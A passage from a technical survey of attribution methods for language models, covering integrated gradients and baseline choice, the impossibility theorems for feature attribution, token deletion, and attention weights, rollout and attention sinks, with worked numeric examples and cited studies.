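A procedure that keeps only the top word would keep "dull" with two baselines and "not" with the other two, even though the model and sentence are the same and every row satisfies completeness. Anyone who uses the scores to select words should therefore try more than one baseline and see which words stay near the top.

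A baseline can replace only part of the prompt. For a translation model, Sundararajan and colleagues set every embedding to zero except those of the start and end markers. In the sentiment prompt, we could likewise keep the instruction and replace only the five words of the sentence. The scores would then explain why this sentence led to "positive", rather than why the prompt led to a sentiment word at all.

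### Between two embeddings

Even with a sensible baseline, the straight path from baseline to input almost certainly passes through vectors that correspond to no token. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens occupies 100,000 points in a space that may have thousands of dimensions, and a line between two of these points is very unlikely to hit another. Halfway along the path, every position in the sentence holds the average of a real embedding and the baseline. In a 50-step sum, only the last gradient comes from an input that could have appeared in training.

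The model returns a number for inputs partway along the path, but its training did not make that number meaningful. The completeness check cannot detect this problem because the sum of the attributions depends only on the model's outputs at the two ends of the path.

### Too much credit for early tokens

Liu and colleagues found a case where using a path appears to make the attribution worse. Their Semantic Scope method scores each token by the length of its plain gradient, with a chosen word's logit as the target. When they applied it to a sentence in which Llama 3.2 1B predicts a person's politics, "Columbia" was the decisive token for the prediction "liberal". They then averaged the gradients along a path from zero vectors, multiplied the averages by the embeddings and took the L2 norm for each token. The early tokens scored so high that "Columbia" no longer stood out.

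To find the cause, Liu and colleagues plotted the gradients at individual points on the path. At the actual input, the gradients match the Semantic Scope scores. About 1% of the way from the baseline to the input, the influence fell overwhelmingly on the earliest positions and declined roughly exponentially after them, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the attention sink. At intermediate points, function words such as "and" often had the highest values. The gradients near the baseline were also large, so they dominated the average. For example, with 20 points, a token whose gradient is 40 at one point and 1 at the other 19 has an average of 2.95, so it would rank above a token whose gradient is 2 at every point.

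The rescaling step inside the model probably contributes to these large gradients. For example, rescaling the vector (3, 4), which has length 5, to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). A vector a tenth as long, (0.3, 0.4), gives the same result, but a tiny change to its first number moves the first output ten times as much, with a slope of 1.28 instead of 0.128. The slope of that output with respect to the second number is −0.96. Multiplying these slopes by the matching entries of the full embedding (3, 4) gives 3.84 and −3.84, which sum to zero but have an L2 norm of 5.4. Part of the excess credit may therefore come from taking the norm, and summing over the dimensions might reduce it.

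The diagnosis is based on this one sentence. Liu and colleagues also ran a broader test on six models, with 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. The models predicted the last word of a story passage in one dataset, LAMBADA, and the last word of an English translation from German in the other. For each attribution method, the researchers replaced the 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens it scored highest with zero vectors, then combined the falls in the correct word's log-probability into one number. Larger falls mean the method found tokens with more influence on the prediction.

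| Model | LAMBADA, gradient × input | LAMBADA, IG | Translation, gradient × input | Translation, IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.12 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1.72 | 1.71 | 1.35 | 1.36 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.56 | 0.69 | 1.36 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.70 | 1.50 | 1.17 | 1.34 |

The results in Liu and colleagues' table support a narrower claim than their conclusion that IG performs poorly for large language models. IG was much worse on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 1B, equally good on both Qwen models, and better than every other method in the translation test with Gemma 3 4B. The result for Gemma 3 1B also depends on how the test removes tokens. When the test used padding tokens instead of zero vectors, IG and gradient × input were almost equal on LAMBADA (0.81 and 0.80). For Llama 3.2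 3B, the gap remained (0.77 and 1.32). Path integration from zero seems to be a problem for some models, but these results don't show that it is a problem for all of them.

### The opposite pattern in GPT-2

Huang and Hahn (2025) report the reverse problem in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*. They divided GPT-2 Small's internal vectors into subspaces, each a group of directions that carries one kind of information, and used IG to find which tokens determine a subspace's contents. The scores were usually too concentrated on the most recent token, and Huang and Hahn advise readers to treat them with caution.

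Both studies start from zero vectors, but they differ in other ways.

| | Liu and colleagues | Huang and Hahn |
|---|---|---|
| Target | logit of a chosen next token | similarity of an internal activation to a reference activation |
| Attention weights along the path | recalculated at each point | fixed at their values for the actual input |
| Points on the path | 20 | 10 |
| Excess credit | early tokens | most recent token |

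The fixed attention weights are a likely reason for the difference. If attention drifts towards the first tokens as the embeddings shrink, fixing the weights instead of recalculating them keeps this drift out of the scores. It also removes any credit that a token gets for directing attention elsewhere. In Huang and Hahn's example, a model reads "A B … A" and copies "B". Their method would highlight only "B", although all three tokens contribute.

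The scores also depend on the target. Because each layer only adds to the vector at a position, an internal vector still contains much of its own token's embedding. After the fifth layer of GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn found that five of the eleven subspaces mostly encode the current token or the few tokens before it. For those subspaces, a high score for the latest token may be correct. When the reference activation comes from the same text, the similarity measure reaches its maximum of 1 at the actual input. Its slope there is zero, so all the credit comes from the altered inputs along the path.

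Huang and Hahn give no figures for the skew, and they also say that the scores usually spread fairly evenly over many tokens, which is hard to reconcile with a skew. So neither study shows that IG generally favours one end of a text. Computing IG for both targets on the same sentences, with and without fixed attention weights, would separate the possible causes.

### Paths through real words

One remedy is to keep the path close to the embeddings of real words. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) starts from the actual word and moves towards the baseline by repeatedly choosing a nearby word as an anchor. It judges a path by the average distance from its points to the nearest real word embedding.

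The points are rarely real words, because each coordinate should also move steadily towards the baseline. If the embeddings had only 20 dimensions and the coordinates were independent, a random word would lie between two others in every dimension with a probability of (1/3)²⁰, or about 1 in 3.5 billion. The algorithm therefore shifts each anchor slightly, so the path runs near real words instead of through them. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) describes a variant that marks evenly spaced points on the straight line and then searches for words around each one.

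These methods search the vocabulary at every step for every token. With 50 steps and 1,000 tokens, they need 50,000 searches, although a program can store the paths for common words. The user also has to choose how many neighbours to consider and how to pick among them, and these choices can change the path and therefore the scores. Large jumps between words make the sum a poorer approximation of the integral. Even if every point on the path were a real word, the words might not form a real sentence, because each position changes independently.

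### One word at a time

*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) addresses this last problem by moving only one word from the baseline to its actual embedding while keeping every other word unchanged. The intermediate sentences should then stay closer in meaning to the original. The paper also uses the mask token instead of the padding token as the baseline. This suits BERT-style models because their training typically hides only about 15% of the tokens, so a sentence with one mask is far closer to their training data than a sentence of masks.

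The change has a consequence that is easy to miss. Only word i moves, so completeness applies to that word alone:

Σₖ SIGᵢₖ(x) = F(x) − F(x with word i at the baseline)

Here SIGᵢₖ is the score of dimension k of word i. Summed over the dimensions, these scores equal the effect of replacing the word, which is an ablation score. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 50 steps, sequential IG takes 50,000 backward passes, while computing the ablation scores directly gives the same totals in 1,001 forward passes, without approximation error. The gradients add only a breakdown by embedding dimension, unless the program combines the dimensions with a norm. Enguehard reports that the method is very effective on various models and datasets, but any test that removes words will favour a score that equals the effect of removing them.

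The scores also no longer add up to the total change in output. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), where ordinary IG gave 1 and 0, sequential IG gives 1 and 1, because replacing either input lowers the output to 0. This is safer for selection, since x₂ no longer looks expendable, but the scores sum to twice the change. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), both scores are 0, because replacing either input alone leaves the output at 1. Similarly, a fact that appears twice in a prompt could score 0 in both places.

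### A baseline from training

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that the model itself has to change. Their Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. Training replaces a random share of the tokens in each block, from none to all, with a mask token, and the model learns to predict the originals. The model thus learns to treat the mask as a sign that a position holds no information, and Madsen and colleagues use it as the baseline for IG.

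Madsen and colleagues call an attribution faithful if its scores predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when someone alters the input (agreement), and if the altered input is of a kind the model was trained on (validity). Suppose that masking a word lowers a logit by 5. If the model was trained on masked inputs, the drop shows how its prediction changes without that word. Otherwise, the drop combines the effect of losing the word with the model's response to an unfamiliar input, and we cannot separate the two effects using that number alone. Madsen and colleagues conclude that zero vectors and padding tokens are not valid baselines for ordinary autoregressive models, which generate one token at a time and never learned to treat either as missing input.

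Applied strictly, the condition would rule out most IG scores for the language models in use today. Meeting it is also a matter of degree, because almost every long prompt is new to a model in some respect and someone has to decide which differences count. Still, the condition exposes an ambiguity that neither completeness nor more steps can remove.

Steerling-8B only partly meets the condition, because it trained on the ends of the path but not on the points between them. Its training replaces whole tokens, so the model receives either the mask or the word, never a vector 40% of the way between them. Madsen and colleagues nonetheless describe the path from the mask to the actual token as a series of states that the model trained on. They define input attribution as the change in the logit when a mask replaces a token. Measuring that change directly would satisfy validity and requires one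 forward pass per token. The paper's four interpretability metrics concern the model's internal concepts, so they don't measure how closely the IG scores match this definition.

The main drawback is that developers have to build the baseline into training. On benchmarks, Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Fine-tuning an existing model on masked inputs would take less compute, but Madsen and colleagues expect weaker guarantees from it, and the attribution scores would describe the fine-tuned model instead of the original.

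## What an integrated-gradients score does not tell you

Even with a well-chosen baseline, an integrated-gradients (IG) score describes the model's behavior along the whole path from the baseline to the input. But people often want to know how the model behaves close to the input, such as whether slightly more of a feature would raise the output, or whether the model responds to the feature there at all. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that IG scores, and those of many related methods, are not guaranteed to answer such questions better than random guessing.

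### Different models with the same score

Two models each take a single input x, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 2. Model A outputs x/2. Model B's output rises from 0 to 1.5 at x = 1.5, then falls to 1 at x = 2. By completeness, the IG score of a single input equals the change in output between the baseline and the actual input. Both outputs go from 0 to 1, so both scores are 1. But a small increase in x from 2 raises A's output and lowers B's.

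The table adds two more models of the same kind.

| Model | IG score | Slope at x = 2 | Output at x = 2 | Output at x = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: x/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.05 |
| B: rises to 1.5 at x = 1.5, then falls | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| C: rises to 1 at x = 1, then falls | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| D: rises to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A positive integrated-gradients score does not imply that increasing the feature would raise the output (Model B), and a zero score does not imply that the feature has no effect (Model C). In Model D, the score is positive even though small changes in x do not affect the output. These scores are exact, so more integration steps would not help.

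The plain gradient gives the correct local direction for all four models, even for D, the saturating function whose rise from 0 to 1 it failed to account for.

These are all ordinary functions. For x ≥ 0, for example, a network can compute B with two ReLU units, as ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 1.5).

### The premises of the theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues extend this kind of example to any number of features. Their theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. Here, "linear" means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature must get the score its own function would get alone. This differs slightly from the meaning in the list of axioms. IG meets both conditions, and so does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. Gradient × input is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it.

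The class of possible models must also include piecewise linear functions, which consist of straight segments and can be produced by ReLU networks. What a user can conclude from a score depends on which models they can rule out beforehand. Someone who knew that the model was a straight line could rule out B, C and D, and could then determine the direction from a score of 1.

This argument holds only if the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. If we moved the baseline in the example from 0 to 1.9, the scores would be 0.05 for A and −0.1 for B, and their signs would match the local directions. For text, a zero vector or mask token is normally much further from the actual embedding than the small changes in question, so the condition is usually met.

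Finally, the user must reach a conclusion from the scores alone. They can apply any rule to the scores, however elaborate, but they can't run the model again on other inputs.

To state the conclusion, suppose the task is to detect whether the output varies with a feature near the input. Sensitivity is the probability that a test reports variation when there is some, and specificity is the probability that it reports none when the output is constant. (This sensitivity is a statistical term, unrelated to the axiom of the same name.) A coin that reports variation 30% of the time, whatever the model, has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. For every such coin the two add up to 1. The theorem states that no test based on the scores can guarantee more:

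specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Both quantities are worst cases over the class of models.

The proof uses models that are sums of one function per feature. By linearity and completeness, a feature's score is the change in its own function between the baseline and the input. We can therefore give the function any shape near the input and still get any score by adjusting the function further away. A function that is constant near the input can thus have the same score as one that varies there, as D and A do in the table. A test that uses only the scores must report variation with the same probability p for both, so its worst-case sensitivity is at most p and its worst-case specificity is at most 1 − p.

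The same construction works for a token, which is a group of embedding dimensions, because we can adjust the function for each dimension separately.

IG satisfies both completeness and linearity, and the theorem takes this as its starting point. It shows that the scores do not justify conclusions about the model's local behaviour. People sometimes read the theorem too broadly, as Sarpong and Commey do when they summarise it as proving that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at the same time.

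### Tests on trained networks

The models in a proof may differ greatly from the models people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They repeatedly trained neural networks to high accuracy on real data, including a table of wine-quality measurements and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They then computed SHAP and IG scores for various features and compared the behavior those scores implied with the networks' actual behavior.

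One task was to say whether the output increases or decreases with a feature, which a rejected loan applicant would need to know before trying to change the decision. The other was to say whether the output varies with a feature at all, as when a developer suspects that an image classifier relies on a watermark. In both tasks, the combinations of sensitivity and specificity were close to what random guessing would achieve.

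Accuracy alone could have hidden this failure. If a network is flat in 90 of 100 features, a test that always answers "flat" is right 90% of the time but misses all 10 of the others. The scores did not beat random guessing on accuracy either.

These results are good evidence that the theorem matters for more than contrived functions. They are weaker evidence about language models, because these networks worked on tables and images, where an input can change slightly and remain valid.

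### How much the worst case matters

A method with no worst-case guarantee may still work well on the models people use. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield et al., 2026) compared IG scores for edits to a model's internal vectors with the effects of removing those edits, and found median rank correlations of 0.58 and 0.68 in two language models. These correlations are far from random, but the comparison concerns complete removal rather than small changes.

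Another reply is that users often know something about the model, and this knowledge can restore the inference. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) develops this idea for tabular data. It starts with all the models a user considers possible and keeps those that agree with the known prediction. An explanation counts as informative if it further restricts how the remaining models could behave on a random sample of other inputs.

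If the model could be any differentiable function, even the plain gradient at an input can't be used to predict the effect of changing that input by a meaningful amount. For example, f(x) = x/2 + 0.001 · sin(1000x) stays within 0.001 of the line x/2, but its slope swings between −0.5 and 1.5. The gradient at one point may therefore have the wrong sign for any change large enough to matter. The gradient becomes informative if slopes are bounded and cannot change too quickly. If the slope is −1 at the input and can change by at most 4 per unit of x, it must stay negative for a distance of 0.25 on either side.

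This qualifies the gradient's success with models A to D. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise describe the gradient as easy to compute but very local. For model B, the gradient has the correct sign down to x = 1.5, where the slope changes.

A similar limit on how fast the slope can change can make an IG score informative about the slope at the input. Models A and B both have an average slope of 0.5 between 0 and 2, and the points on that path lie on average 1 unit from the input. If the slope could change by no more than 0.4 per unit, the slope at the input would be at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. Model B would then be impossible, and a score of 1 would guarantee that the output was rising at the input. Such a limit would be hard to defend for a language model on a path from the zero vector, where Liu and colleagues found very large gradients.

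Collecting more explanations does not replace this kind of knowledge. Günther and colleagues prove that, on the same rich classes of models, no finite number of gradient or SHAP explanations is informative. They still consider explanations useful for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional wrong lead does little harm. A court or a bank would need to know the limits on the model's behaviour as well as the scores.

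### Querying the model directly

Anyone who can run the model can often answer the local question without attribution. Running models A and B at x = 2.1 gives 1.05 and 0.9, which shows which way each output moves for that change. Bilodeau and colleagues propose repeated queries of this kind as a remedy and prove that they can answer questions the scores can't.

To test whether the output varies with a feature within a distance δ of the input, we can evaluate the model at n random points in that range and report variation if any output differs from the original. If the output is constant, the test never reports variation. Suppose instead that the output differs from the original by at least ε somewhere in the range and its slope never exceeds L in magnitude. Then it differs from the original over a stretch of length at least ε/L, so each random point detects the variation with probability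 at least ε/(2Lδ). With ε = 0.1, L = 1 and δ = 0.5, that probability is at least 10%, so 50 points all miss the variation with probability at most 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

The number of model runs needed rises steeply if several features can change together, because the runs have to cover combinations of their values. A grid with 10 values per feature has 100 points for two features and 10 billion for ten. A complete search of this kind is infeasible for an embedding with thousands of dimensions. A narrow question, such as the effect of moving one embedding in one specified direction, may take only a few runs.

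### Deleting a token is a different question

Shortening a prompt makes large changes, since each token is either present or absent. For large changes, the comparison between IG and the gradient is reversed. If deleting the feature means setting x to 0, the output falls by 1 in both A and B, matching their IG scores of 1. Gradient × input also gives 1 for A, but it gives −2 for B, which wrongly implies that deletion would raise the output. The impossibility theorem does not apply here because the change goes all the way to the baseline.

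This advantage depends on using the same replacement for scoring and deletion. Suppose a program scores tokens with a baseline of 0 but deletes them by inserting a mask whose value is −1. Model A outputs −0.5 at the mask, so deletion lowers its output by 1.5. If model B is flat below 0, deletion lowers its output by only 1, although the two models' scores are equal. Removing a token from the text altogether is another kind of deletion, and it also shifts the positions of later tokens.

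Interactions between tokens can make IG scores mispredict the effect of deleting tokens, even when the replacements match. Suppose the output is 1 if three tokens are all present and 0 otherwise, modeled as x₁x₂x₃ with a baseline of zero. IG gives each token 1/3, but deleting any one of them lowers the output by 1. Over all seven ways of deleting one or more tokens, the absolute errors of the IG scores add up to 3. The lowest total that any three scores can achieve is 2, for example by giving each token 1/2.

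*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) proves lower bounds of this kind for simple polynomials and calculates that the unavoidable error from scoring features individually grows exponentially with the number of features. Scoring groups of features can avoid this error. In the example, a single score of 1 for the three tokens together is correct for every deletion if the whole score is lost when any of them is deleted. Finding the right groups in a real prompt is difficult.

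The effect of deleting any single token can be measured directly by running the model once on the original prompt and once with each token deleted. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, reduce this computation for long prompts. They assign each token a variable that gradually masks it from attention, and treat the target as a function of all these variables. The gradient at the full prompt gives the linear part of each token's effect exactly. Derivatives along random combinations of the variables estimate the nonlinear part. For the few tokens whose estimates are least certain, the effect is measured directly.

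The error guarantee requires the model to be stable, meaning that the higher-order terms of the function shrink fast enough. The number of calls needed for an error of order ε is then proportional to √log(1/ε)/ε. Halving the error slightly more than doubles the number of calls, but a longer prompt does not increase it. Liaw and colleagues prove that no method with the same kind of access can do substantially better. In experiments on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, they found behaviour consistent with stability. Each call computes derivatives, so the method needs the model's weights. The guarantee also depends on how the dials work, and researchers have not agreed on how to build them.

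The effects of deleting tokens one at a time may not sum to the effect of deleting them together, but one extra run without those tokens gives their joint effect exactly. A procedure can therefore use IG to select a candidate set of tokens, then check it by running the model without them.

When the aim is to keep a few tokens rather than delete a few, it is useful to check whether the prediction stays the same after some of the other tokens are added back. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) shows an image in which the selected regions are enough for a classifier to recognise a loggerhead sea turtle, but adding three more regions changes the answer to "coral reef". The paper defines the stability rate as the share of possible additions, up to a chosen size, that leave the prediction unchanged, and estimates it from random additions.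 Estimating the rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes at most 738 samples, however long the input is. If 59 random additions all leave the prediction unchanged, we can be 95% confident that no more than 5% of the possible additions would change it. This needs far fewer runs than testing every combination, but the additions that do change the prediction could include the one that matters to the user.

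## Attention weights as a measure of relevance

A transformer computes its attention weights during the forward pass, so they take no extra computation, while integrated gradients (IG) takes dozens of extra backward passes. The weights also need no baseline and are easy to read, because each is a share of a total. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, called visualising them the easiest and most popular way to interpret a model's decisions. But a token can receive a large weight and have little effect on the output, or the reverse.

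### From thousands of weights to one score per token

Each attention head gives a token its own weight, so a single relevance score has to combine them. The simplest score averages the last layer's weights over its heads, using the weights from the last position, where the model predicts the next token. This average treats all heads alike. If one head gives "not" a weight of 0.8 and seven others each give it 0.02, the mean is about 0.12, even if that one head determines the prediction. Some later methods learn how much each head should count.

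Attention weights are also not specific to a target output. IG gives different scores for the logits of "positive" and "negative", but the model computes a single set of attention weights before it produces either logit. These weights are never negative, so they cannot show that a token lowered a logit.

The last layer has a further problem, because the vectors it mixes are themselves mixtures from earlier layers. Abnar and Zuidema's attention rollout traces the weights back to the input tokens. Each layer adds the output of attention to the vector already at a position, and rollout assumes that the two parts count equally. If W is a layer's matrix of weights, averaged over heads, and I is the identity matrix, then

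A = 0.5W + 0.5I

rollout = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁, for a model with L layers

Take the two-token prompt "not dull" in a model with two layers. The position of "not" can only give weight to itself, so its row is always 1 and 0. These are invented weights from the position of "dull":

| Layer | Weight on "not" | Weight on "dull" | Entry of A for "not" | Entry of A for "dull" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
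| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

As *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains, each rollout score is a sum over paths. Information from "not" can reach the final vector at "dull" directly in layer 2, or it can move to the position of "dull" in layer 1 and stay there:

score of "not" = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52

score of "dull" = 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

The last layer's weights rank "dull" first, but rollout ranks "not" first. Without the identity matrix, "not" would score 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88. The result therefore depends heavily on the assumed equal split.

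Abnar and Zuidema also propose attention flow, which treats the entries of A as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from each token. A path then counts for its smallest entry instead of the product of its entries, and both words score 0.6. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) cites a proof that attention flow gives Shapley values while raw attention weights cannot be Shapley values. However, attention flow divides the flow through the attention graph among the tokens, not the model's output.

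Abnar and Zuidema tested these scores on a small six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the model should rely on "key". They replaced each token in turn with a token for unknown words and recorded the change in the predicted probability. They then calculated rank correlations between the attention-based scores and these changes, and between the attention-based scores and input gradients.

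| Score | Correlation with replacement effects | Correlation with gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weights, first layer | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Raw weights, last layer | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout, all layers | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Attention flow, all layers | 0.70 | 0.61 |

Rollout is much better than the last layer's weights, but the raw weights of the first layer do almost as well without any tracing. With DistilBERT, a larger model that classified film reviews, the correlations with gradients were only 0.09 for the last layer's weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) criticizes Abnar and Zuidema for comparing their methods only with raw attention.

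Neither of these models generates text from left to right. In a model that does, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that this biases rollout and flow toward the first tokens. The bias grows with depth. If the example had twelve layers, all with the weights of layer 1, "dull" would keep 0.6¹² of its own score, or about 0.2%, and "not" would get the remaining 99.8%. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of positions that can receive information from each token before applying either method.

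### The vectors that the weights multiply

An attention weight does not reflect the length of the value vector it multiplies. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09 to a head's output, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 adds one of length 0.5.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured this product in BERT, which processes a whole text at once. They include the matrix that follows each head, so that f(x) is the vector a token would add to the layer's output if it had a weight of 1. Its actual contribution has length

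‖α f(x)‖ = α ‖f(x)‖

In 992 passages from Wikipedia, the attention heads gave large weights to full stops, commas and the separator token that marks the end of a passage. Most of these tokens contributed little to the output, because the vector f(x), which the weight multiplies, was short where the weight was large. For separator tokens, the rank correlation between the weight and the length of f(x) was −0.69.

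For ordinary words it was −0.06, so their weights are not systematically misleading in this way. The length of f(x) varied fairly little within a typical head, with a standard deviation of 22% of the mean, so differences as large as the one in the example are probably uncommon among ordinary words in BERT. However, frequent words tended to have shorter vectors (a correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and length), although their weights were no lower. A map of weights alone would therefore somewhat overstate the contribution of words such as "the".

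The length of a token's contribution vector also does not determine how much the token matters. Two contributions of equal length can point in opposite directions and cancel, and a long one may point in a direction that later layers barely use to compute the target.

### Attention sinks

Separator tokens in BERT are an early example of attention sinks. In models that generate text, the sink is usually the first position, often a beginning-of-text marker. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B goes to this position.

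Softmax weights must add up to 1, so an attention head cannot give every position zero weight. Its output is still close to zero, however, if most of the weight falls on a token with a very short value vector. One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B gives nearly all its weight to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the beginning marker. In the example that Barbero and colleagues plotted, the marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. The head therefore changes the text's representation substantially after an apostrophe and hardly at all elsewhere.

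*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token attracts so much weight because its key, though also short, points in nearly the same direction as the queries. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces this to a few early layers that give certain tokens extreme values in a few dimensions. Normalisation then turns these vectors into almost the same vector in every prompt, so their keys hardly vary. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sink arises from the structure of left-to-right attention and requires no semantic content. A high weight on the first token is therefore poor evidence that the opening of a prompt influenced the answer.

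An obvious remedy is to drop the sink and rescale the other weights, but this can change the ranking when several heads are involved. These weights are invented:

| | Sink | Token X | Token Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Head 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Mean after rescaling each head | – | 0.57 | 0.43 |

Y has the higher weight in the plain mean, but X overtakes it after rescaling, because head 1 then counts as much as head 2 even though it was nearly inactive. Averaging the heads before dropping the sink avoids this.

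A sink can also matter a great deal to the computation. When Barbero and colleagues changed one word of Gemma 7B's input from "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the vectors at other positions if they had also removed the beginning marker. They argue that sinks keep deep models from mixing tokens so thoroughly that the tokens' vectors become alike. Removing a sink can therefore have a large effect even when its contribution α‖f(x)‖ is close to zero, because its weight moves to all the other tokens.

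*One Token Is Enough* (2026) offers further evidence that a sink needs no content. Diffusion language models improved when they had an extra sink token, even when its value vectors were set to zero in every layer. This may not hold for models that also process images, since *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work that finds structured, global information in their sinks.

### What a position contains

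In "The plot was not dull", the position of "dull" can take in information from "not" in an early layer. A head in a later layer may then give that position a large weight because of the negation it now holds. The weight would appear under "dull" on a heat map.

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to each vector inside BERT. The token at a given position usually remained the largest single contributor to that position's vector, but its share fell steadily with depth as context mixed in. Labelling a position with its original word is therefore a reasonable approximation in early layers but becomes less accurate in later ones.

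They also prove that different weights can produce exactly the same output. Let three tokens have the one-dimensional values 1, 2 and 3:

0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2

0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2

The second token looks least important in the first line and most important in the second, but the rest of the model receives the same number. If the weights are positive and add up to 1, other such weights with the same output exist whenever the text has at least two more tokens than the value vectors have dimensions. BERT's heads have 64 dimensions, and prompts for current models are often thousands of tokens long. Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the weights that doesn't affect the output. In BERT's middle layers, this removes the peak on the separator tokens.

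The model still computed one particular set of weights, and its queries and keys might never produce the alternative weights. A central question in a dispute that had begun earlier the same year was whether such hypothetical weights are evidence against using the real ones to measure relevance.

### The dispute of 2019

The models in this dispute were mostly recurrent classifiers, not transformers. A recurrent network processes the text forwards and backwards and produces a vector for each word, which may include information from the whole text. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a label. Each text therefore has one set of weights, which researchers commonly displayed as an explanation of the label.

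Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that a faithful explanation should agree with other measures of importance, and that very different weights should lead to different predictions. They compared attention weights with gradients, computed with the attention weights held fixed, and with the effect on the prediction of removing each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair of words. A τ of 0.4 means that two rankings agree on 70% of pairs, and a τ of 0.1 means 55%, where chance would give 50%.

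| Task | Recurrent network, with gradients | Recurrent network, with removal | No mixing between words, with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences (SST) | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| Sentiment of reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.05 / 0.14 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.44 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 |

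Each cell has two figures, one for each label. The last column is for a simpler network that processes each word separately before attention combines them. Agreement is much higher in that column, which suggests that much of the problem arises because the recurrent network mixes information between words. That would fit what Brunner and colleagues found in BERT.

Jain and Wallace then changed only the attention weights. They shuffled the weights of each text 100 times and found many texts where this barely changed the prediction, even when one word had held most of the weight. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while moving the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial weights highlighted "was", but the prediction was the same. They concluded that a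 heat map of the original weights is misleading about why the model called the review negative.

The diabetes task was an exception. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, probably because a few specific words in the record identify the disease. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients are not a ground truth and that many irrelevant words with nearly tied scores could lower τ.

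In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested only whether attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, whatever words those vectors represent. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and reran the final layer. Erasing the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than erasing a random one, so the weights carry some information. But in 84% to 90% of the texts, depending on the dataset, neither erasure changed the predicted label. This is surprising because these models applied attention to whole sentences, and a text typically had ten or fewer.

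They next erased items from the top of a ranking down until the label changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. For ten of the 16 models that mixed words before attention, ranking by the gradient with respect to each weight needed fewer erasures than ranking by the weight itself in over half of the texts. For all 16, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Multiplying the gradient by the weight often did slightly better. In models without mixing, the weights did about as well as the gradients or better, which again suggests that mixing is part of the problem.

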